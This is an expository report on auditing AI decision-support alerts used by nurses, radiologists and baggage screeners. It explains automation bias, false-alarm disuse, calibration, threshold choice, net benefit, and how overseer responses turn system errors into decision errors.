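# Auditing AI Decision Support When Human Overseers Act Quickly on Its Outputs

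## The system, the overseer and the time available

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a human overseer, who makes the decision and can accept, reject or ignore the output. Organisations tend to install these systems where there are many cases and few are dangerous, so the overseer has seconds or minutes for each case and spends most of their time on cases where nothing is wrong. Auditors check whether the scores are accurate, whether they stay accurate for different groups of people and after conditions change, and how good the overseer's decisions are when made quickly using those scores.

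### A nurse, a radiologist and a baggage screener

Sepsis is a dysregulated response to infection, and treatment does more good the earlier it starts. At two emergency departments in San Diego, a deep-learning model called COMPOSER reads electronic health records as the data arrive and alerts the nurse when it predicts sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) lists the nurse's possible responses, which include saying that she will notify the physician immediately, that she suspects no infection, or that treatment is already in progress. The hospital chose nurses because they open patients' charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and never open the chart that carries the alert. The model produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses answered a little over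 half of them by saying they would notify a physician. The time available depends on local rules. *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes one hospital's protocol, which gives the nurse five minutes from the electronic alert to finish a first assessment.

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use AI support. The software tags some examinations as normal in advance. The radiologist reads the others first, and if she finds nothing suspicious in one that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert marks the region and she must accept or reject it.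 Among 260,739 women in the AI group, this alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that set off the alert, 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified and 16 seconds for those it tagged as normal. Part of that gap must come from the images, since normal ones are easier to read, but the "normal" tag is also advice, and radiologists spent the least time on the examinations that carried it.

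Airport screeners have even less time. Explosives-detection software draws a red frame around any part of an X-ray image that might contain explosive, and at many airports the screener then has at most 15 seconds to clear the bag or send it for a search by hand. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) reproduced this task with professional screeners in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. Their results, discussed below, show both ways an overseer can go wrong.

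### Ten thousand cases

The base rate is the share of cases that have the condition the system looks for. It was about 6 in 1,000 for cancer in the German programme. For prohibited articles in cabin bags, it is so low that airports raise it to 2–4% by projecting stored images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real luggage and by running covert tests. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that are flagged, and specificity is the share of cases without it that are not flagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct.

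Suppose a system assesses 10,000 cases at a base rate of 3%, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Non-cases | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,150 | 8,850 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 180 / 1,150, or 15.7%, so a little more than five alerts in six are false. The same figure follows from the rates alone:

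PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)) = 0.018 / 0.115

At a specificity of 90%, the system raises false alerts on 970 of the 9,700 non-cases, while it can find at most 300 true cases. If only the base rate changes, the PPV rises to 72% at a base rate of 30% and falls to 3.5% at the mammography programme's 0.6%. Overall accuracy hides these problems, since the system classifies 89.1% of cases and non-cases correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would score 97%.

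Reading the alerts also takes staff time. At 20 seconds each, 1,150 alerts take about 6 hours and 23 minutes, of which one hour goes to the 180 true alerts and the rest to the false ones. Twenty seconds is a reasonable figure for a glance. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* reports on 616 alerts that primary care physicians opened. When the physicians did not go on to the patient's record, they kept the alert on screen for a median of 15 seconds and a mean of 26. Investigating an alert takes longer. In the five minutes after opening one, they spent a mean of 106 seconds on the patient, and at that pace the 1,150 alerts would take about 34 hours.

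Staff often spend much less than 20 seconds on an alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system with 53,106 interruptive alerts a month, equivalent to roughly 71 hours of work, or just under five seconds each. It also cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* treats a dismissal within one second as a habit because the physician is unlikely to have taken in the content.

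Most systems compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alerts, so a system's sensitivity and specificity apply only at a particular threshold. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 20% of the cases scored 20% turn out positive. Halving every score in such a system would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores, but about 20% of the cases now scored 10% would turn out positive. Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm a false alert does compared with a missed case, and the measure called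 net benefit expresses this trade-off as a single number.

All of these figures are averages over a set of cases, so they depend on which cases are included. A subgroup is a part of that set that the auditor scores separately, such as women, patients over 80 or the images from one make of scanner. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it processes in use. As the arithmetic above implies, a change in the base rate alone is enough to make a PPV unreliable. A "case" can also mean either a patient or a single score. COMPOSER works on live data and can score a patient many times during one stay, so 10,000 patients can produce many more than 10,000 scores.

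### Following the system when it is wrong

Reliance is how far the overseer's final decision follows the system, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. (Human-factors researchers often speak of "compliance" when an operator follows an alarm and keep "reliance" for following the system's silence. In the wider sense the word covers both.)

The study of overreliance developed in aviation, as flight computers took over route planning and fault diagnosis. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, with airline-style cockpits in mind, described automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They tested pilots on flight scenarios where this bias could cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output without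 checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. A gauge that strayed into the red returned to normal after ten seconds, so a late response counted as a miss.

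Of the six events the aid did not announce, aided students missed 2.44 on average, while students who had no aid and saw the same gauges missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Compared with the unaided group, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the twelve events are, and in a cockpit or an emergency department they may well be the ones that matter most.

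The students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was actually right 94% of the time. A person can call a system unreliable and still stop checking it, so asking overseers how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for watching what they do.

The participants were undergraduates working for course credit, and the joystick kept their hands and eyes busy throughout. The second point probably matters more. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and linked the neglect of monitoring to situations where several tasks compete for the operator's attention. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced dependence.

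### Ignoring the system when it is right

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". They traced disuse mostly to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had already pointed out that even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold will have a low positive predictive value (PPV) when the danger is rare, and that operators then respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined the same problem in cars, where few alarms can be real because collisions are so infrequent. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*,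 designers usually set thresholds very low so as to miss nothing, which causes many false alarms and reduces operators' trust, a result usually called the cry-wolf effect.

It would be unfair to blame all of it on carelessness. In the 10,000-case example, an overseer who dismisses every alert unread is right 84% of the time, but she finds none of the 180 true cases.

The airport experiment shows disuse and overreliance in the same people. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger analysed 98 screeners, who looked for guns, knives and bombs hidden inside electronic devices; two-thirds of them had the explosives software. It flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms, a PPV of 26%. When the devices lay in separate trays, screeners dismissed 42% of the true alarms and missed 60% of the bombs that the software had not flagged. When the devices stayed inside packed bags, they dismissed 54% and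 missed 82%. These rates imply that screener and software together caught about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, compared with 75% for the software alone. Screeners with the software did, however, dismiss around nine in ten of the false alarms, and with devices in trays they found more bombs than colleagues who had no software.

A later experiment had the opposite result. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave 99 screeners the same 15-second limit and software that again flagged 75% of the bombs. Screeners and software together found 90–93%. The screeners told correct alarms from incorrect ones and caught most of the bombs the software missed, typically answering in a little over three seconds. Two differences could explain this result. The bombs were of a kind that trained screeners recognise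 well, with wires and detonators that were not hidden inside a laptop or a kettle, and 60% of the alarms were correct. The experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences, but the first seems the more likely reason that screeners caught the unflagged bombs, because they can correct the software only if they can see what it missed.

Findings also vary outside airports. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, counts 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some nurses in these studies ignored alarms or switched them off. In driving, however, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers heeded warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. False alarms make disuse likely, but nobody can predict how much from the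 positive predictive value (PPV).

### What a test of the system leaves open

Testing the system alone establishes only the figures in the table of 10,000 cases. If overseers treated the 180 true alerts in that table as the screeners treated theirs, they would act on about 104 of them under the easier condition and 83 under the harder one, with the same software, AUROC and threshold. An auditor also cannot apply a standard discount for human error, because in the 2025 experiment the screeners added to what the software found. Kshatri (2026) makes the practical version of this argument for sepsis alerts in *From AUC to Action*, arguing that a higher AUROC should not be the endpoint and that emergency departments should ask whether an alert changes care safely and at an acceptable burden.

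Auditors therefore need several kinds of evidence. They can use stored cases with known outcomes to measure calibration, sensitivity and PPV, overall and by subgroup, at low cost but without an overseer. Running the system in silent mode, where nobody sees its output, tests it on live cases but also leaves out the overseer. In controlled experiments, researchers can plant wrong advice and vary the time limit to see how overseers respond to errors, though usually in a quiet room and with far more targets than in real work. Trials and usage logs from deployed systems record real decisions under real pressure, but the correct answer is often unknown, and the overseer's action may have changed it. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* notes that few medical models have moved beyond development and validation on past data, and that even fewer of those that reached randomised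 trials have shown a clinically meaningful benefit.

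## Calibration and the choice of an alert threshold

An AUROC measures how well a system ranks cases, but an alert goes off at a particular score, so its effect depends on how closely that score matches the actual risk. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and the traditional cut-off for intervening is 20%. In a test on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom, their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. At the 20% cut-off, however, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, which had the slightly higher AUROC, would select 206. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain the difference in *Calibration*. QRISK2's estimates matched the observed rates, but NICE Framingham's were too high, so men it scored at 20% had a lower actual risk.

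### Four levels of calibration

Mean calibration, the loosest level, requires only that the average score equal the share of cases that turn out positive. Auditors express it as the ratio of observed to expected events, with the expected number being the sum of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculate it for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women who had surgery, 434 had a malignant tumour, while about 353 were expected from the scores, a ratio of 1.23. A system that gave every patient the base rate would pass this test but be useless.

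Weak calibration also requires the right spread of scores. Auditors check it with two logistic regressions on the log-odds of each score, L = ln(p / (1 − p)):

Calibration intercept: log-odds of the event = α + L

Calibration slope: log-odds of the event = a + βL

The intercept α should be 0. A positive value means that the scores are too low on average, and a negative value means that they are too high. The slope β should be 1. If it is below 1, the scores are too extreme (too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones), which often happens when a model has learned the noise in its development data. If it is above 1, the scores are not extreme enough.

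A model for blocked coronary arteries has both faults. Its developers built it on data from 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had the disease, and found an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. With that intercept alone, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 26%. The scores were too high in Innsbruck, although an auditor who looked only at the two base rates would have expected them to be too low.

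In an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, Stevens and Poppe argue that the calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration, although 30 of the 40 papers they reviewed that used it interpreted it that way. ADNEX, for example, had a slope of 0.93, which is close to ideal, but its intercept of 0.81 showed that it underestimated the risk of cancer.

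By "calibration", most people mean moderate calibration, in which scores match observed rates across the whole range. The usual check is a calibration plot of observed rates against scores. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee a good plot, because errors in different parts of the range can offset each other. For a precise curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without, which means nearly 6,700 patients at a base rate of 3%.

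Strong calibration requires predicted and actual risk to agree for every combination of inputs, and nobody achieves it in practice. Suppose a system gives two kinds of patient the same 10% risk, when the true risk is 2% for one kind and 18% for the other. If the two kinds are equally common, their average risk is 10%, so the system is moderately calibrated even though its estimate is wrong for every patient. Auditors can partly check for this problem by drawing separate calibration plots for subgroups, as the 2024 paper does for women before and after menopause.

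### Single-number measures and the choice of bins

Two common measures compress all of this into one number. With N cases, scores p and outcomes y (1 for an event, 0 for none), they are:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (cases in bin / N) × |average score in bin − observed rate in bin|

The ECE requires the auditor to sort cases into bins by score, and the answer depends on how she does it. Take 400 invented cases:

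| Score | Cases | Positive | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 15% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 25% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 35% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The same scores can produce a different ECE depending on how the auditor bins them. With one bin per score, every gap is 5 percentage points and the ECE is 0.05. With two bins divided at 20%, the errors cancel and the ECE is 0, because the average score and the observed rate are both 10% in the lower bin and both 30% in the upper bin. With one bin per case, the ECE is 0.30, because each outcome is either 0 or 1 and never matches the predicted probability.

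Chance can also produce a nonzero ECE when the scores are perfect. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people, scored them with the true probabilities, and found an average ECE of 0.033. An auditor who finds an ECE of 0.03 in a sample of that size therefore cannot tell whether the scores are miscalibrated, and an ECE reported without its bins and sample size is nearly impossible to interpret. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is stricter but depends on the bins in the same way.

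The Brier score needs no bins, but it does not measure calibration alone. It is 0.1525 for the 400 cases, and replacing every score with the observed rate would only reduce it to 0.15. It also depends heavily on the base rate. At a base rate of 3%, a system that gave every case a score of 3% would have a Brier score of 0.029, which looks excellent even though the system does not distinguish between cases.

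### Deriving the threshold from harm and benefit

The right place for a threshold follows from what happens when someone acts on an alert. Let p be the probability that a case is a true one. Give a value U to each of the four outcomes: acting on a true case (TP), acting on a non-case (FP), missing a true case (FN) and leaving a non-case alone (TN). Acting has the higher expected value when

p × U_TP + (1 − p) × U_FP > p × U_FN + (1 − p) × U_TN

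Write B for U_TP − U_FN, the benefit of acting on a true case, and H for U_TN − U_FP, the harm of acting on a non-case. The inequality becomes p × B > (1 − p) × H, and the two sides are equal at the threshold t:

t / (1 − t) = H / B, or t = H / (H + B)

Rothblum and Yona quote one set of values for colorectal cancer: −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for a cancer found and treated, −1 for a needless procedure and 0 for a healthy person left alone. With these values, B = 89 and H = 1, so the threshold H/(B + H) is 1/90, or 1.1%. The formula doesn't include the base rate or the AUROC.

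Few hospitals can put numbers on all four outcomes, but clinicians can often say how many false alarms they would accept for one true case. Choosing a threshold of 10% means accepting nine. The harm from false alerts includes lost staff time. Primary care physicians spent 106 seconds on a patient after opening an alert, and at that rate nine false alerts take about 16 minutes. Whoever chooses 10% is therefore judging that finding one true case is worth at least that much staff time. People will disagree about the right threshold. For ADNEX, which helps surgeons decide between advanced and conservative surgery, discussions with clinicians in several countries gave a range from 5% (19 needless advanced operations per cancer) to 40% (three needless operations for every two cancers).

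Many developers instead choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this choice has no basis in the decision the alert supports, since it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and implies a threshold equal to the base rate. At a base rate of 3%, this means accepting 32 false alerts for each true one, whatever the alert is for.

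### Net benefit on the 10,000 cases

Once t is fixed, the same exchange rate can score the system. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method, decision curve analysis, in 2006. It counts true positives and subtracts false positives at their relative harm:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

In the example of 10,000 cases, with t = 0.10, a false positive counts for one-ninth of a true positive:

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
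|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the alerts | 180 | 970 | 0.0180 − 0.0970/9 = 0.0072 |
| Act on every case | 300 | 9,700 | 0.0300 − 0.9700/9 = −0.078 |
| Act on no case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system is as valuable as one that finds 72 true cases in 10,000 with no false alerts. The maximum possible value is the base rate, 0.03. Acting on every case is far worse than doing nothing, because it finds all 300 true cases but also leads to 9,700 needless interventions.

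Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that acting on alerts is better than acting on no case exactly when the PPV is above t, and better than acting on every case exactly when the event rate among unflagged cases is below t. In the example, the PPV is 15.7% and the event rate among unflagged cases is 120/8,850, or 1.4%, so the alerts are useful to anyone whose threshold lies between 1.4% and 15.7%. Staff who would accept at most four false alerts per true one (t = 0.20) would do better to switch them off.

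The result also depends on where the system runs. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* expresses net benefit in terms of sensitivity, specificity and base rate, so we can estimate it for another setting by changing only the base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity but the German mammography programme's base rate of 0.6%, net benefit at t = 0.10 would be −0.0074.

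A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t over the range that clinicians consider reasonable, next to the lines for acting on every case and on none. ADNEX lies above both lines from 5% to 40%. Its net benefit at 10% is 0.443, far higher than 0.0072, largely because nearly half of these women had cancer. Performing advanced surgery on all of them would score about 0.428. The model adds roughly 0.014, equivalent to about 130 fewer needless operations per 1,000 women, with no extra cancers missed.

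*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares decision curves with Brier curves, which are similar plots from computer science that show losses instead of benefits. Both methods rank the same model highest at any one threshold, but their values at different thresholds are not comparable without further assumptions, because net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1 and lets the harm of a false positive vary. An auditor should therefore not average a decision curve into a single score.

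### How miscalibration moves the threshold

All of this assumes that a score of 10% means a risk of 10%. If it does not, staff who set the alert at a score of 10% are really using the true risk of cases at that score as their threshold. ADNEX's calibration intercept of 0.81 means that a score of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 20%. A surgeon who set the threshold at 10%, believing that she was accepting nine needless operations per cancer, would actually be accepting about four.

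Overestimating risk can make an alert worse than no alert. Suppose that the scores in the 10,000-case example are accurate and the alert goes off at 10%. A second version of the system overstates every risk, so that a stated risk of 10% now corresponds to a true risk of 3.3%. It flags the original 1,150 cases and another 2,000 whose true risks are between 3.3% and 10%, and 100 of these additional cases are true cases. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 93%, but with 280 true alerts and 2,870 false ones, the PPV is 8.9% and net benefit falls from 0.0072 to −0.0039. By the hospital's own valuation, having no alert would be better, yet a reader who saw only AUROC and sensitivity would rate the second version as equal or better.

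Underestimation leaves patients whose true risk is above the threshold without an alert, and the system can end up worse than acting on everyone. Hoessly notes that overestimation is the more likely problem when the threshold is above the base rate, and underestimation when it is below. Alerts for rare dangers mostly have thresholds above the base rate, so their auditors should worry most about scores that are too high.

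Van Calster and colleagues' simulation shows underestimation at work. The base rate was 30.4% and the threshold 10%, and acting on everyone would have a net benefit of about 0.227. The true probabilities scored 0.231. Several distorted versions kept the ranking, and so had the same AUROC of 0.746:

| Scores | Net benefit at 10% | Accuracy at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.231 | 0.408 |
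| Log-odds raised by 0.75 (too high) | 0.229 | 0.331 |
| Log-odds lowered by 1 (too low) | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Log-odds doubled, then lowered by 1 | 0.161 | 0.708 |

The last two are worse than acting on everyone without a model, yet they have the best accuracy. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, but a threshold of 10% implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

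The obvious remedy is to recalibrate the scores on local data. Rothblum and Yona ask what to do when some error will remain and nobody knows its direction. Suppose the threshold is 5%, so that the benefit of a true positive is 19 times the harm of a false one, and a patient scores 4%. If the score is too low, withholding treatment could do great harm, and if it is too high, treating does little harm. They derive the threshold that minimises the worst possible loss for a given size of error. It can differ from the original threshold when harms and benefits are sufficiently unequal, and in this example it is lower. In tests on predictions for patients with traumatic brain injury, the adjusted threshold gave better results in some cases. However, lowering an alert threshold produces more false alerts, and the calculation gives each one the same weight, however many came before it in a shift.

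### Seeing an alert or seeing the number

How well calibrated a system needs to be depends on what the overseer sees. If the screen shows only an alert, she learns only that the score is above the threshold. Calibration errors that do not move a score across the threshold do not change what she sees. For example, if the threshold is below 30%, a system that states 60% for a true risk of 30% raises the same alert as one that states 30%.

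For a more extreme version in the simulation, the researchers divided every probability below 10% by ten and pushed every probability above 10% towards 1. The ECE rose from 0.033 to 0.470, but net benefit at the 10% threshold stayed at 0.231 because no case crossed that threshold. Users of an alert-only display would not notice the difference, but a display that shows the score would show 91% for a patient with a true risk of 12%.

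An overseer who sees the number may use it in ways that a fixed threshold does not allow. She may apply a higher threshold to a frail patient for whom the treatment is dangerous, decide which of four alerts to answer first, or quote the figure to a family. Each use needs accuracy in a different part of the range, so an auditor of such a system should ask for the whole calibration plot. For an alert-only system, the part around the threshold and the PPV matter most, at least until someone changes the threshold. (How people actually respond to displayed confidence is a separate, experimental question.)

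### Human-aligned calibration

Even a perfectly calibrated number can mislead someone who has other information. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, for example, but the health record may contain neither fact. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that if a sensible overseer would act at some level of her own confidence and of the system's, she would also act if either were higher. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the system is perfectly calibrated and the overseer's own confidence rises with the true risk, but every way of combining the two confidence levels that fits this assumption is worse than the best possible one.

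An invented example with a threshold of 10% shows how this can happen:

| System's score | Nurse's own view | Cases | True cases | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Not worried | 900 | 20 | 2% |
| 5% | Worried | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 15% | Not worried | 500 | 110 | 22% |
| 15% | Worried | 500 | 40 | 8% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, with 50 true cases among the 1,000 patients scored 5% and 150 among the 1,000 scored 15%. The nurse's worry is also informative, since 11.7% of the patients who worry her are true cases, compared with 9.3% of the others. Yet among the patients who worry her, those scored 5% are more likely to be true cases than those scored 15%. One possible reason is that a harmless condition raises both the score and her concern in many patients, while her worry about a low-scoring patient comes from something the system has no data on.

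The best policy is to act on the two middle rows but not the last. No consistent nurse would do that, because it means ignoring patients whom both she and the system rate as higher risk. Her best consistent policy is to act on the last three rows, which yields 78 net true positives instead of 89. She would also struggle to learn the better policy from experience, particularly with only seconds per patient.

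Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a system human-aligned if it has no such reversals, meaning that the observed rate is never lower when both confidences are equal or higher. They allow a tolerance α for the size of a reversal and for a small share of cases that break the rule. With that tolerance, some consistent policy falls short of the best policy by at most α × (B + 1.5H), where B and H are the benefit and harm defined above, and it matches the best policy if there are no reversals.

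One way to do this is to calibrate the system separately within each level of the overseer's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the system would take the nurse's view as an input and show 2%, 30%, 22% or 8%. But she has to record her view before she sees the score, and an alert that interrupts her shows the score first. The German mammography software comes closer to meeting this requirement, since its alert appears only after the radiologist has found nothing suspicious.

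The evidence that alignment improves decisions is suggestive at best. The two researchers analysed an existing dataset in which people judged the period of a painting, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, which American city a photograph showed, and whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. They used 15,063 predictions from 471 participants, who gave their confidence before and after seeing the classifier's. Participants raised their confidence in line with the classifier's, as assumed in the theory. The cities task had only one reversal and was the only task in which people with the classifier did better than the classifier alone. In the income task, the worst reversal was 30 percentage points. But the tasks may differ in many other ways, and the researchers say the comparison does not show that aligning a system improves decisions on a given task. They returned to the question in *Human-Alignment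 Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025).

### Which measures to report

A 2024 paper by Van Calster and colleagues, published in a medical journal as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), gives the most detailed guidance on measures. It assesses 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be "proper", meaning that no set of wrong probabilities can be expected to score better than the correct ones. It should also be either purely statistical or a true measure of decisions that accounts for how serious each kind of error is. Seventeen measures meet both requirements, and only the F1 score meets neither.

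| Advice | Measures |
|---|---|
| Report | AUROC; a calibration plot, preferably smoothed; net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar cost measure; a plot of the scores for events and non-events |
| Optional | Observed-to-expected ratio; calibration intercept and slope; ECE; Brier score; sensitivity with specificity; PPV with negative predictive value |
| Avoid | Accuracy; balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity); Youden index; F1 (the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity); Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between alerts and outcomes); area under the precision-recall curve (PPV plotted against sensitivity); partial AUROC |

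They regard the ECE as optional because it does not show the direction of the error, which determines whether patients get too much treatment or too little. The 2019 paper also advises against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, an older significance test for calibration, because its p-value shows neither the kind nor the extent of the miscalibration.

Other researchers recommend some of the measures in the bottom row, usually because events are rare. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) cites Chicco and Jurman, who prefer the Matthews coefficient to accuracy and F1, and Brodersen and colleagues, who recommend balanced accuracy when the classes are unequal in size. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes an auditing tool that recommends average precision, an approximation to the area under the precision-recall curve, when events are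 rare, and the ECE as one of its default calibration measures. Van Calster and colleagues reply that a measure that responds to how rare events are in the population does not thereby account for how serious an error is for the decision. This seems right for alerts. A low PPV is a problem for the staff who answer them, but net benefit already includes a penalty for every false alert, with a weight that somebody has had to state. The guidance does not cover tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where it is unclear what would count as a true negative.

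In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) accept net benefit when the threshold is known, but argue that it often is not, and that the Brier score then deserves a larger role. The Brier score equals the average loss from errors over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Assel and colleagues had objected in 2017 that this includes thresholds no clinician would use, so that 90% counts as much as 10%. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. This could help a hospital choose between two products before its wards have agreed on a threshold. Once they have agreed, net benefit at that threshold is the more direct measure. Flores and colleagues also treat separately the case where staff can check only a fixed number of patients, such as the ten with the highest scores. The decisions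 then depend on one another, and the PPV among those ten ranks systems in the same order as net benefit.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for the other measures but not for net benefit, because they argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected value however uncertain it is. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty in net benefit too. Auditors have good reason to follow Hoessly, because they also have to decide whether to collect more data. In the 10,000-case example, the 95% interval for net benefit runs from about 0.0045 to 0.0099. With the same rates in a sample of 1,000, it would run from −0.0014 to 0.0158, and the audit could not rule out that the alerts do more harm than good.

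## How a system error becomes a decision error

The net benefit of 0.0072 calculated above assumes somebody acts on every alert and on nothing else. Real overseers dismiss some alerts and find some cases the system missed. The harm from a wrong output and the benefit from a right one both depend on the overseer going along with the output.

### The four cases

In a yes-or-no decision, the system is right or wrong and the overseer follows it or does not. Two of the four combinations end in a wrong decision:

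Final error rate = P(system wrong) × P(follows | wrong) + P(system right) × P(does not follow | right)

The bar means "given that the system is". An overseer who leaves an unflagged patient alone has also followed the system.

Suppose the overseer of the 10,000 cases dismisses 40% of the true alerts and 70% of the false ones. She then acts on 108 of the 180 true alerts and 291 of the 970 false ones. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.0108 − 0.0291/9 = 0.0076, slightly better than acting on every alert. She misses 72 true cases and spares 679 people a needless intervention, which at one-ninth each is worth about 75 true cases. The gain is small because 9.6% of the alerts she dismissed were true, just under the 10% threshold. At a hospital with a 5% threshold, the same behaviour would cut net benefit from 0.0129 to 0.0093.

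There are also 120 true cases with no alert. Suppose staff would find half of them without the system, but only a quarter when they know it has raised no alert. They would then find 30 instead of 60, so 30 more people would go untreated. Missing those 30 cases reduces net benefit by 0.0030, about two-fifths of what the alerts add.

| | Overseer follows | Overseer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| System right (8,910) | 8,838 correct | 72 wrong |
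| System wrong (1,090) | 381 wrong | 709 correct |

The final error rate is 453 in 10,000, or 4.5%, compared with 10.9% for the system alone. But the number of true cases found has fallen from 180 to 138, a drop that is not visible in the error rate for the same reason that it is not visible in accuracy. If staff without the system would find half of the 300 true cases, they would find 150, so staff and system together would find fewer than either alone.

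That does not prove the system is harmful, because the example leaves out needless interventions that staff would make on unflagged patients, with or without the system. It also assumes that she dismisses alerts at the same rate throughout a shift, that a patient whose alert she dismisses is never reassessed, and that acting on a true case brings the full benefit no matter how late she acts.

### Failing on the same cases

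Staff who find half of all true cases will find half of the system's 120 misses only if their own misses have nothing to do with the system's. If the cases that defeat the software also defeat people, staff could miss all 120, and if people happen to be good where the software is weak, they could miss none. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put this into a formula for a radiologist and a tool that each look for signs of cancer:

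P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. If the covariance is zero, the example gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 60 of the 300 true cases.

In practice, human and AI errors are often positively correlated. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined independent human and AI judgements from ten datasets, using a second person to settle disagreements. The second person gave the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. The second person had not seen the AI's answer, so deference cannot explain the difference.

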